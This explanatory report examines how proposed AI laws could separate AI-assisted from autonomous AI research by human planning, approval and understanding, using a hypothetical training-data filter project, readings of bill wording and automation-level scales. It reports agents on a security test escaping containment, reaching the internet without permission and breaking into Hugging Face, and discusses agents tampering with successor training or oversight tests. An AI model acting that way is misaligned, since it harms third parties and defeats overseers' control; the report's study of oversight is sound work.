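# Telling AI-assisted from autonomous AI research by how much a human directs it

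## The question, and how AI research is done today

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable, cheaper or safer. It begins when someone chooses a question and ends when a lab adopts a result, for instance by using it to train its next model. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. In the past two years, the leading AI companies have handed much of it to AI systems, and several proposed laws and treaties would restrict AI systems that improve AI "on their own".

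That phrase is hard to apply. A researcher may type one sentence in the morning, leave a team of AI systems to work on it all day, and click "accept" in the evening. One way to decide whether the AI did that research on its own is to look at human direction, meaning how far a person planned, approved and understood each step. If an inspector could measure human direction, a law could permit AI-assisted research, in which AI does part of the work and a person directs it, and restrict autonomous AI research, which AI carries from start to finish with little or no human direction.

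### From autocomplete to agents

The coding tools of the early 2020s were a form of autocomplete. A programmer typed the start of a line, a language model proposed the rest, and the programmer accepted it or kept typing. With chatbots, a person could also ask for a short piece of code, copy it into a text editor and try it. In both cases the person ran the program, noticed when it failed and decided what to change.

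A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, with or without a person watching. When a program fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the file and runs the program again, until the program works or the agent gives up. *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dates the shift to coding agents to 2025. The number of lines of code each engineer there added per day held steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents could work for hours and pass tasks to other agents. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that a count of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Agents can also complete longer tasks. In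 March 2024 Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its successor could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours.

Agents that can do AI R&D could use that ability to design and build their own more capable successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that develops its successor fully autonomously, and holds that this has not happened and may never happen. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used it more loosely for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he says is "starting to happen across the industry" (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). The definition matters for regulation because a ban on the strict version would restrain nobody today, while a ban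 on the loose version would restrain every leading lab.

The strict version may be close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI believes it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

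### Why some people want a limit

The case for a limit usually starts from a feedback loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. As AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D, a lab in effect gains a larger research workforce. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Older technologies fed back on themselves too, since better chips power the tools engineers use to design chips, but in this loop machines would do more of the work.

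Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. Each advance enlarges the AI workforce, but as the easy ideas run out, each further advance takes more work to find. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, stays at a constant pace if *r* is exactly 1, and keeps speeding up if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues rely on historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

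Researchers need computing power to test ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software advances alone could not set off an intelligence explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that way.

An acceleration of this kind could produce dangerous capabilities before society has defences against them. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and inject the vaccine. A government or company that got far ahead of the others could also escape the institutions that keep it in check. And people who no longer take part in research could lose the chance and the skill to notice when it goes wrong.

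Labs could lose oversight of AI research even without an intelligence explosion. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that labs cannot guarantee that their agents pursue the goals their developers intend. A lab might therefore unknowingly hand its research to an agent with other goals, which could tamper with its successor's training or with the tests meant to catch the problem. In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each assigned to work alone on a security test, set up a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models intended for release. The incident showed that agents can defeat containment, but it is weaker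 evidence about research because the agents were taking a test, not doing AI R&D.

The companies share much of this worry but continue the work. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, but argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety and build defences against dangerous AI. Anthropic would welcome the option of a slowdown that labs could verify, but fears that an unverified one would let the least cautious developers catch up. The scope of Kaplan's sentence depends on the phrase "without human oversight", which a legislator who adopted it would have to define.

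### A research project in six steps

A hypothetical project shows what there is to oversee. A lab wants to cut the cost of its training recipe, the mixture of data, code and settings it uses to train a model. The work has six steps.

1. Choose the question. The lab decides to look for savings in training, and settles on whether it can throw out part of the training text without making the model worse.
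2. Design the experiments. Someone decides to train small models on several trimmed sets of text, to compare them with a small model that saw everything, and to fix in advance how much loss of quality would be too much.
3. Write the code: a filter that picks which text to drop, and the changes to the training program.
4. Run it. Someone starts the training runs, watches them and restarts the ones that crash.
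5. Read the results. One filter seems to save a fifth of the computing cost at no loss of quality. Someone has to judge whether the saving is real and whether it would hold for a model a thousand times larger.
6. Decide whether to adopt. The lab puts the filter into the recipe for its next large model, or it does not.

The project is deliberately ordinary because, according to Anthropic, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart. A cheaper recipe also contributes to the feedback loop, because the lab can spend the savings on a larger model or more agents.

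### Who does each step in late 2026

Choosing the question is still mostly a human job. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That small fraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan takes few words and one paragraph can determine a team's work for a month. Google reports some use of AI to come up with research ideas. In the invented project, a person would probably have asked for savings in training, and an agent might well have suggested trimming the text.

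Who designs the experiments seems to vary with the kind of problem. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents studied an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

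Contributors to an open model for mathematics and search described their work differently in *ZGCM-1* (2026). They rated AI as highly autonomous in running experiments and in deployment, but people still specified the procedures for designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm, and AI carried them out. The invented project of trimming training text is closer to Anthropic's case because it has a ready-made score, the quality kept per dollar spent.

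Agents now write most of the code. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's shared codebase. Its share had passed 80% by May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues report that it exceeded 90% by November. Google's chief executive put the figure at 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said that engineers approve the code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cautions that figures from different companies do not measure the same thing. The figures also count every line equally, whether it belongs to a routine test file or a change to the training algorithm. Agents still fail at some hard tasks: Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in OpenAI's November figures they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference,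 the software that runs a finished model.

Some engineers have largely stopped reading code as well as writing it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague of Selsam's who posts as "roon" recalled that people were still reading it one or one and a half model generations earlier. These two remarks do not show how common the habit is, but the volume of code makes them plausible. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes one practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived.

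Agents also start and watch the runs, where their numbers matter most. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone, according to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026). In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and by November they used 5.7.

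Some published systems write and run code in a single loop. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes three AI agents (Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer) that autonomously wrote, changed and ran training code across more than 220 experiments. People wrote the program that coordinated the agents. With a similar system, the invented lab could hand over both the code and the runs, and its researchers might hear nothing more about the project until they received a table of results.

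Accounts differ on who reads the results. OpenAI says its staff judge which results to pursue, and its data partly support this, since over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Bodkin and colleagues object that this count does not distinguish a researcher who understood the code from one who saw a bad output and asked again. The researcher who posts as roon went further, writing that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, OpenAI's model, to read what the first produced. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Staff build tools to keep track of the agents instead.

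People still make the large decisions about adoption. Pistillo and colleagues find that decision-making is the least automated part of AI R&D, and that chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees make the consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. It is less clear who makes the small ones. A filter that trims training text might enter the training recipe as one code change among thousands. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge, and human review has become a bottleneck. No committee would treat adding the filter as a decision to build a successor, but changes of that size may add up to much of the difference between one model and the next.

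If AI led all six steps, the project would be a closed loop, even if people in the same organization were doing other work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a ladder of AI adoption. At step 4 of the ladder, "the loop is fully closed" and Claude starts most of the agents. He placed Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4".

### Why a ban needs a finer line

A statute that simply forbade AI to do AI research would cover nearly all current work in the field, including research on safety. Claude is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D and leads about a quarter of it. OpenAI and Google describe using AI in nearly all their technical work. The ban would also cover smaller groups, because coding agents have spread far beyond the large labs. Anthropic found that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had more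 than doubled since late 2025.

A legislature might want that. It would then be banning most AI R&D, or the use of coding agents in it, and could write the law in those terms. A drafter who wants a narrower law has to distinguish between kinds of use, and one way is by how much a human directs the work.

Classifying AI research by how much a human directs it is awkward if the concern is speed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October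 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But whatever the true figure, the speed-up came while people still set the direction, so a rule aimed only at undirected research would not affect it. Human direction matters more if the concern is that people will lose the ability to notice a faulty line of research and stop it.

At any step, a person can direct research in three ways, and each gives a drafter a possible test:

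- Plan: a person decided what to investigate, and how, before the work began.
- Approve: a person who could have refused agreed to the plan, the change or the decision before it took effect.
- Understand: the people responsible can explain, without help from an AI, what the agents did, why they did it and what the result shows.

The answers can differ within a single project. A manager might ask for cheaper training and accept the text filter after reading a one-page summary. The manager has approved the filter but planned nothing beyond the goal, and may not know which texts it drops. In another project, an agent might propose the filter unprompted, and a researcher might spend two days examining it before adding it to the recipe. No human planned that project, but someone approved it and understood it. Both projects would fail a rule that required human planning, approval and understanding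 at every step, and both would pass a rule that required only one of the three.

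## What proposed bans say about human involvement

The project to trim training text can be used to compare the proposals. Suppose agents do all the work, and one researcher approves each of the six steps by clicking "accept" without opening a file. Each click is a sign-off, meaning a recorded human approval of a plan, a change or a decision. All six sign-offs are nominal, because the researcher did not examine the agents' work. A drafter who wants to limit autonomous research presumably wants the ban to cover this project, but it might be lawful under several of the proposed texts.

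None of the proposed bans is in force, so no court has interpreted them. Courts usually start from the ordinary meaning of a statute's words and try to give every word some effect. If a criminal statute is still ambiguous, they tend to prefer the reading that favours the defendant.

### "Explicit human approval and assistance"

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West. Their 2024 consensus statement contains an early version of the human test. As Bodkin and colleagues quote it, no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". The scientists wrote this as a red line rather than a law, but a legislator could copy the sentence into a bill.

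Silence does not count as "explicit" approval, so a lab would fail the test if its software treated a change as approved whenever nobody objected within an hour. The lab would pass if someone clicked to approve the change. Approval ordinarily means agreement, and people often agree to things they have not read. The law treats unread agreement differently in different fields. A signature usually binds a person to a contract even if they have not read it, but a patient's signature on a consent form does not protect a surgeon who never explained the operation.

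Bodkin and colleagues take the stricter view that approving AI-written work is meaningless without understanding it, so a lab can adhere to the statement only if its people understand the work. Their argument relies on the purpose of the sentence, and a lab might answer that the scientists could have added "understanding" to their list and did not. It is also unclear how much one approval covers. A researcher could approve each change separately, or announce in January that the agents may adopt any change that passes the tests until December, and both approvals would be explicit.

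"Assistance" is a bigger obstacle for the researcher. The sentence joins the two nouns with "and", so approval alone is not enough. If a court treats "assistance" as a separate requirement, a person must contribute something to the improvement besides consent, which six clicks do not do. But the sentence sets no minimum, so the lab could reply that the researcher chose the goal and the company supplied the chips. If supplying chips is assistance, every project passes, because people provide the hardware for every AI system. If the help must be intellectual, a court would have to decide whether, for instance, contributing the problem and the scoring rules is enough, as people did in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors.

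The sentence also reverses the usual roles, with the AI doing the improving and a person helping. Under this wording, an AI could lead a project as long as a person helped.

The strictest words in the rule are "should be able to", because they cover what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. A lab could therefore break the rule by giving its agents the access to make unapproved changes, even if they never made one. If the agents could have put the text filter into the recipe without waiting for the researcher's click, the lab would not comply, however carefully the researcher reviewed the change. There are practical reasons to make unapproved changes impossible, since agents that ignored the limits of a security test, as OpenAI's did in 2026, might also ignore a written instruction to wait for approval.

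The word "itself" is a last difficulty, because the model that writes the filter is not the model that the lab later trains on the filtered text. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is and traces the idea back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that could design better machines. The improved machine was already a different one in Good's version. The 2024 scientists anticipated the problem by applying their red line to the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability, as well as to exact copies. A statute that used only the words "improve itself" would let a lab argue that no model had improved itself, because one version wrote the code and another benefited from it.

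### "On their own"

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act in September 2026 by sharing a summary with the news channel CNBC. The bill's wording may differ from the summary's. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or "change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own" until federal safeguards are in place and a new agency has approved the activity.

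Whether human involvement matters to the ban on recursive self-improvement depends largely on which words "on their own" applies to. The phrase comes at the end of the sentence, after the ban on models that alter their goals or their off switches. Courts often apply a closing phrase only to the words just before it. On that reading, a project that counted as recursive self-improvement would be unlawful even if the researcher read every file. Courts sometimes apply a closing phrase to a whole list instead, in which case the ban on recursive self-improvement would cover only models that improve themselves on their own.

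Even then, "on its own" has several ordinary meanings, and they lead to different verdicts on the same project.

- It can mean without help. A pupil who solves a problem on her own has still done so if the teacher ticks the page unread. In this sense the agents trimmed the text on their own and the project is banned. A project might be banned too if a researcher spent two days examining the filter, because the examination began after the agents had finished.
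- It can mean unprompted, as when an office clerk reorganizes the files on his own. The researcher asked for cheaper training, so the agents did not act on their own, and the project would be lawful even if nobody had approved anything afterwards.
- It can mean without permission. The researcher's clicks gave permission, so the project is lawful.

The clicks affect the outcome only if "on its own" means without permission, and in that case a click made without reading counts as much as a careful one.

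If "on their own" does not apply to recursive self-improvement, the ban's scope depends on how the bill defines that term, and some definitions make human involvement matter again. Under Anthropic's definition, which requires full autonomy, a lab could argue that one human decision anywhere in the project takes it outside the ban. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, defines the term as the ability of a model to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Clicking approve without reading gives the model no guidance, but the researcher's opening request for savings in training arguably does.

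Khanna's summary also describes criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. An engineer who adopted the text filter could claim to have believed that a person's approval kept the project outside the ban, and a vague phrase would strengthen that defence. However, the researcher's clicks can at most keep the project outside the ban, because only the federal agency can authorize a project that falls inside it.

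Another bill in Congress uses similar words but would only set up monitoring. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to track how capable leading AI systems are becoming at doing AI R&D "on their own". Federal evaluators could also ask developers for their estimates of "work completed without human review", according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office.

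The project would be lawful under this bill, but the lab would still have to decide whether to count its six steps as reviewed. Reviewing something ordinarily means looking at it, so an honest estimate would class all six as unreviewed. But a lab whose software logs every acceptance as a review could class them all as reviewed. The bill would let evaluators request the method behind an estimate as well as the number, so they could notice if a lab had done this.

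### Texts that put the limit elsewhere

California lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills on 7 December 2026. It would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and strengthen human oversight, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). State senator Jerry McNerney's proposals include the pause and a separate measure requiring outside evaluators to provide continuous human oversight of AI development, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The researcher's clicks would not satisfy that measure, because the researcher works for the lab and appeared only six times. But oversight can mean little more than watching. If the evaluators could not refuse a step or could not follow what they saw, their oversight would be no better than the inattentive researcher's.

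State senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would mainly limit computing power. It would cap the share that the leading labs devote to AI systems that build more capable successors, and would make the labs wait before using a new model internally to train others. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust both limits every quarter. A cap of this kind doesn't depend on whether the researcher approved the filter, but someone has to decide which computing counts towards it. If a lab could leave out experiments that people direct, the researcher could keep the whole project out of the total by clicking approve six times without reading.

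The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, made a similar demand without mentioning human involvement. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026), a statement of 28 September 2026, calls on countries to press companies to limit the practice until researchers have found out how to make it safe. Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, credited the idea to the United Nations human rights chief. The statement does not define recursive self-improvement or specify how tight the limit should be. This wording may be enough for a public appeal, but a court could not tell from it whether the text-filter project was covered, with or without approval.

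Other proposals deliberately leave out human involvement. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw AI systems based on what they can do, covering any that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose Article VIII restricts research by subject, so the same restriction would apply to a person working alone with a notebook and to a thousand AI agents. Neither text gives a lab a reason to collect signatures to show human involvement, although rules of this sort have their own drawbacks.

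### Separating routine development from self-improvement

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit that works on emerging security problems, is trying to define the line that Brakel's statement leaves undefined. It began the work in August 2026 in partnership with the Future of Life Institute and with a grant of $875,000, according to *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

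Its working definition has two stages. First, an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable. Then the improved version makes further improvements. The text-filter project changes a training process, so it meets part of the definition. It is less clear that the project makes a model "meaningfully more capable", since the filter only makes training cheaper until the lab spends the savings on a larger model. A leading lab would easily meet the second stage, because its next model will almost certainly help develop the next training recipe.

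This definition doesn't mention people. A project has the same status whether the researcher approves steps without reading them or checks every line, so there is no incentive to stage approvals, but the drafter still has to set a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* expects self-improvement to come from many compounding gains rather than one breakthrough, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause.

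In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article of a series, initiative lead Krystal Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule about configurations would concern how a lab sets up its systems. For example, it might depend on whether the model that wrote the text filter also judged the results. An inspector could establish that without asking how attentive the researcher had been.

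A Chinese proposal from July 2026 combines that idea with human approval. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI starts building itself", sets out five tiers of regulation:

1. Ordinary research assistance, with no extra limits.
2. Automatic optimization towards a fixed goal, which must run in isolation and leave logs.
3. Systems that propose their own hypotheses and change model structure, which need restricted resources and outside testing.
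4. Systems that carry out most of the research process, which need a special licence and continuous audits.
5. Full recursive self-improvement, for which unsupervised development would in principle be forbidden.

The text-filter project could fall in tier 2, because its goal and score are fixed in advance, or in tier 4, because the agents did nearly everything. The lab would have an obvious reason to prefer the lower tier. The proposal also has four "gates". The deployment gate would require a human to approve every major change, and the researcher's click might well satisfy it. The evaluation gate would separate the stages of the work so that no one system could carry out the whole cycle. The click would not satisfy this gate, because the lab would have to show that a different system or a person had judged the filter.

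AI researchers interviewed for a 2026 study by Field, Douglas and Krueger were sceptical that anyone could define an effective red line for automated AI R&D. One said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of the 25 interviewees nevertheless ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk.

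A ban based on human involvement can be enforceable and still fail to prevent what it was meant to prevent. A rule such as "No change may enter a training recipe without a recorded human approval" is concrete enough for software to enforce, but a lab could obey it while its agents improved its models ten times faster than people could. "No AI system may set off an intelligence explosion" describes exactly the outcome such a ban is meant to prevent, but nobody could use it to decide whether a particular experiment is allowed.

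The objection is serious but not decisive, because many laws restrict something measurable that tends to go along with harm. A speed limit is only loosely connected to dangerous driving, but it still saves lives because faster cars are generally more dangerous. Requiring human approval could work in the same way if projects that people approve tend to be safer than projects they do not. However, a driver has to slow down to comply with a speed limit, whereas a lab that knows the rule can produce approvals without directing any more of the work.

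A group of 25 is also too small to show what the whole field thinks, and the answers may depend on where people work. In interviews written up by the newsletter The Attack Surface, researchers said that leaders of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic regularly discuss recursive self-improvement, and that the idea meets more scepticism in universities. One explanation they gave was that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies.

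### The precedent from weapons

Diplomats have argued about how to word human involvement in another field, autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack a target without further action by a person. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Campaigners want a rule that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

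The two phrases would allow different things. "Meaningful" sets a minimum, even if nobody has agreed what it is, but the "appropriate" level can rise or fall with the situation. For a missile defence system that has seconds to respond, it may be close to none at the moment of firing. "Control" suggests that a person can still change the outcome, while a commander can exercise "judgment" hours earlier, when deciding to switch the system on.

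In the text filter case, the researcher's decision to start the agents in the morning could count as "appropriate human judgment." "Meaningful human control" would be harder to claim because the researcher opened no files, though they could have stopped the work by pressing a button.

In 2019 the governments taking part in the talks accepted that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons and that the existing laws of war apply to the weapons. They have not agreed on how much human control is enough, when a person must exercise it, or what evidence would prove that they did, and they have not produced a binding treaty. At a New York forum in September 2026, which Brakel's institute cosponsored, ministers and UN officials were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin that November.

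The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) dates from June, and House members announced a separate Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July. The House bill would write human oversight requirements into federal law but exempt missile defence. In a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), one of the bill's supporters, Sofia Guerra of the campaign group Win Without War, named "rubber-stamp approvals" as one way these systems can fail. Representative Don Beyer said that no machine should have the power to decide to kill "on its own". He evidently meant without a person's authorization, which is the meaning of the phrase that a nominal sign-off is most likely to satisfy.

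The weapons debate's standard of "meaningful human control" is harder to apply to AI research than to an attack. An attack happens at a particular time and has identifiable victims, so an investigator can ask who decided on it and what they knew. A lab may change its training recipe thousands of times before it has a more capable model, and no single change amounts to the decision to build it. But researchers have far more time to decide than an air-defence crew, which may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The usual argument for letting a machine act first is therefore much weaker in research, and a legislator could reasonably demand more of a researcher than of the crew.

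## Grading research by automation level

Most of the proposed bans sort research into two kinds, the work AI does on its own and everything else. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a six-grade scale. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations that economists use to study which tasks machines could take over. O\*NET's entries are too broad for AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and find solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does.

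Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, who designed the scale, also wrote a finer list of more than sixty tasks, drawn from published work and their own brainstorming and grouped into six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for instance, covers watching and repairing training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping finished models working for users. They split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They made the list for forecasting, because they wanted to measure directly how close AI is to doing AI research instead of inferring it from computing power or benchmark scores.

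They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automates it. The table gives their rubric, with writing the text filter as an invented example.

| Level | Epoch AI's rubric | Writing the text filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing. | A programmer writes the filter without AI. |
| 1, marginal | AI is "occasionally convenient" for lookups, brainstorming or polishing a write-up, but the same people do the work in the same way. | The programmer asks a chatbot for the name of a function. |
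| 2, assists | AI meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task. The "human mostly drives and reviews everything". | The programmer writes the main logic, lets AI draft the rest and reads every line. |
| 3, collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction". The human "still makes calls and stitches things together". | An agent writes the filter in four pieces. The programmer decides what counts as a duplicate page and joins the pieces. |
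| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a "high-level ask". The human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". | The programmer asks for a filter that drops a fifth of the text, sends the first version back and approves the second. |
| 5, autonomous | AI works "end to end with little or no human involvement". | An agent writes the filter and adds it to the shared code, and nobody looks. |

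### Grading the text-filter project

Suppose a conscientious researcher runs the whole project with the help of agents. The grades might come out like this:

| Step | Who does what | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | An agent lists ten ways to cut training costs, and the researcher picks trimming the text. | 2 |
| Design the experiments | An agent drafts a plan. The researcher changes the size of the test models and sets the permitted loss of quality. | 3 |
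| Write the code | Agents write all of it from the plan. The researcher skims it and sends one part back. | 4 |
| Run it | Agents start, watch and restart the runs. The researcher reads a nightly summary and stops one run. | 4 |
| Read the results | Agents draw the charts. The researcher asks for two more comparisons and judges whether the saving would hold at scale. | 3 |
| Decide whether to adopt | The researcher argues for the filter at a meeting, using a memo that an agent drafted. | 2 |

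The project has no single level. Its steps average level 3, but the average means little because the levels only rank tasks, and the gap between levels 1 and 2 may be far smaller than the gap between 4 and 5. A law about "projects at level 4" would need a rule for combining the levels of a project's steps. This project would be at level 4 if the rule used the highest level and at level 2 if it used the lowest.

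An inattentive researcher who makes a high-level request and then clicks "accept" six times without opening a file could reasonably be graded level 4 or level 5. The request and the approvals fit part of the definition of level 4. But the researcher never supervises or corrects anything, and six clicks amount to little involvement, so level 5 fits too.

### How Anthropic built its index

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D Claude carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D", describes the method:

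1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its records for July 2026, including internal work logs and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.
2. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. The 378 most specific nodes are particular kinds of task.
3. Claude investigated how staff and agents carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

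In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured (level 4), up from under 1% in February. None of the work was at level 5. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so over 64% was at level 3 and under 10% was at level 2 or below. Anthropic drew up its list of tasks from July's records, so it presumably worked out the February figure retrospectively. If so, the list may leave out work that people did in February but had stopped doing by the summer.

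Epoch AI started from the literature and Anthropic from its own files, so their lists differ in length and detail. OpenAI also uses Epoch AI's list, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it publishes how often its agents succeed in each task category, not automation levels. A rule about human direction needs automation levels because they measure how much a lab lets its agents do, whereas success rates measure what the agents can do when asked.

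### Who gives the grade

Denain, Kwon and Ho gave their own opinions and call the exercise quite subjective. For its index, Anthropic graded its own research, using its own model to judge work in which that model took part. The model will underestimate how much people did if researchers steer a project in conversations that leave no record, and may overestimate it if the files contain approvals that nobody thought about.

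Some of what a model reports about AI work is easy to check. In a study of its coding agent, Anthropic had a model label each session from its transcript, then compared the labels with records that its software keeps automatically. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. No software automatically records whether a person's direction was "close", so the nearest substitute is to have several people grade the same tasks separately and see how often they agree.

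Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the raters are, because most of Anthropic's work is at one level. Suppose two raters each put 64% of tasks at level 3, 26% at level 4 and 10% lower down, but assign the grades at random. They would agree on about 49% of tasks by chance (0.64² + 0.26² + 0.10²). If two raters with the same grade distribution agree on 80%, their Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieve, is (0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.61. That would be good enough for forecasting, but a lab facing prosecution could point out that two honest raters disagree on one task in five.

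Disagreements of that size would greatly change the estimated share of Anthropic's research that AI leads. The share might be 39% if one in five level 3 tasks could just as well be at level 4, but it would fall to 21% if one in five level 4 tasks belonged at level 3.

Another option is to survey the staff. The AI R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey about how staff used its model. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, the granularity of its questions and how it framed them. A researcher who says that Claude "does most of my work" may mean level 2 for one task and level 4 for another, so a survey would have to ask about each task separately.

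Outside evaluators are more independent, though they may be no more certain. METR had internal data and staff interviews when it studied the pace of research at Anthropic. It still reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain. How closely humans direct research is harder to define than its pace. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams and have them monitor figures such as the index.

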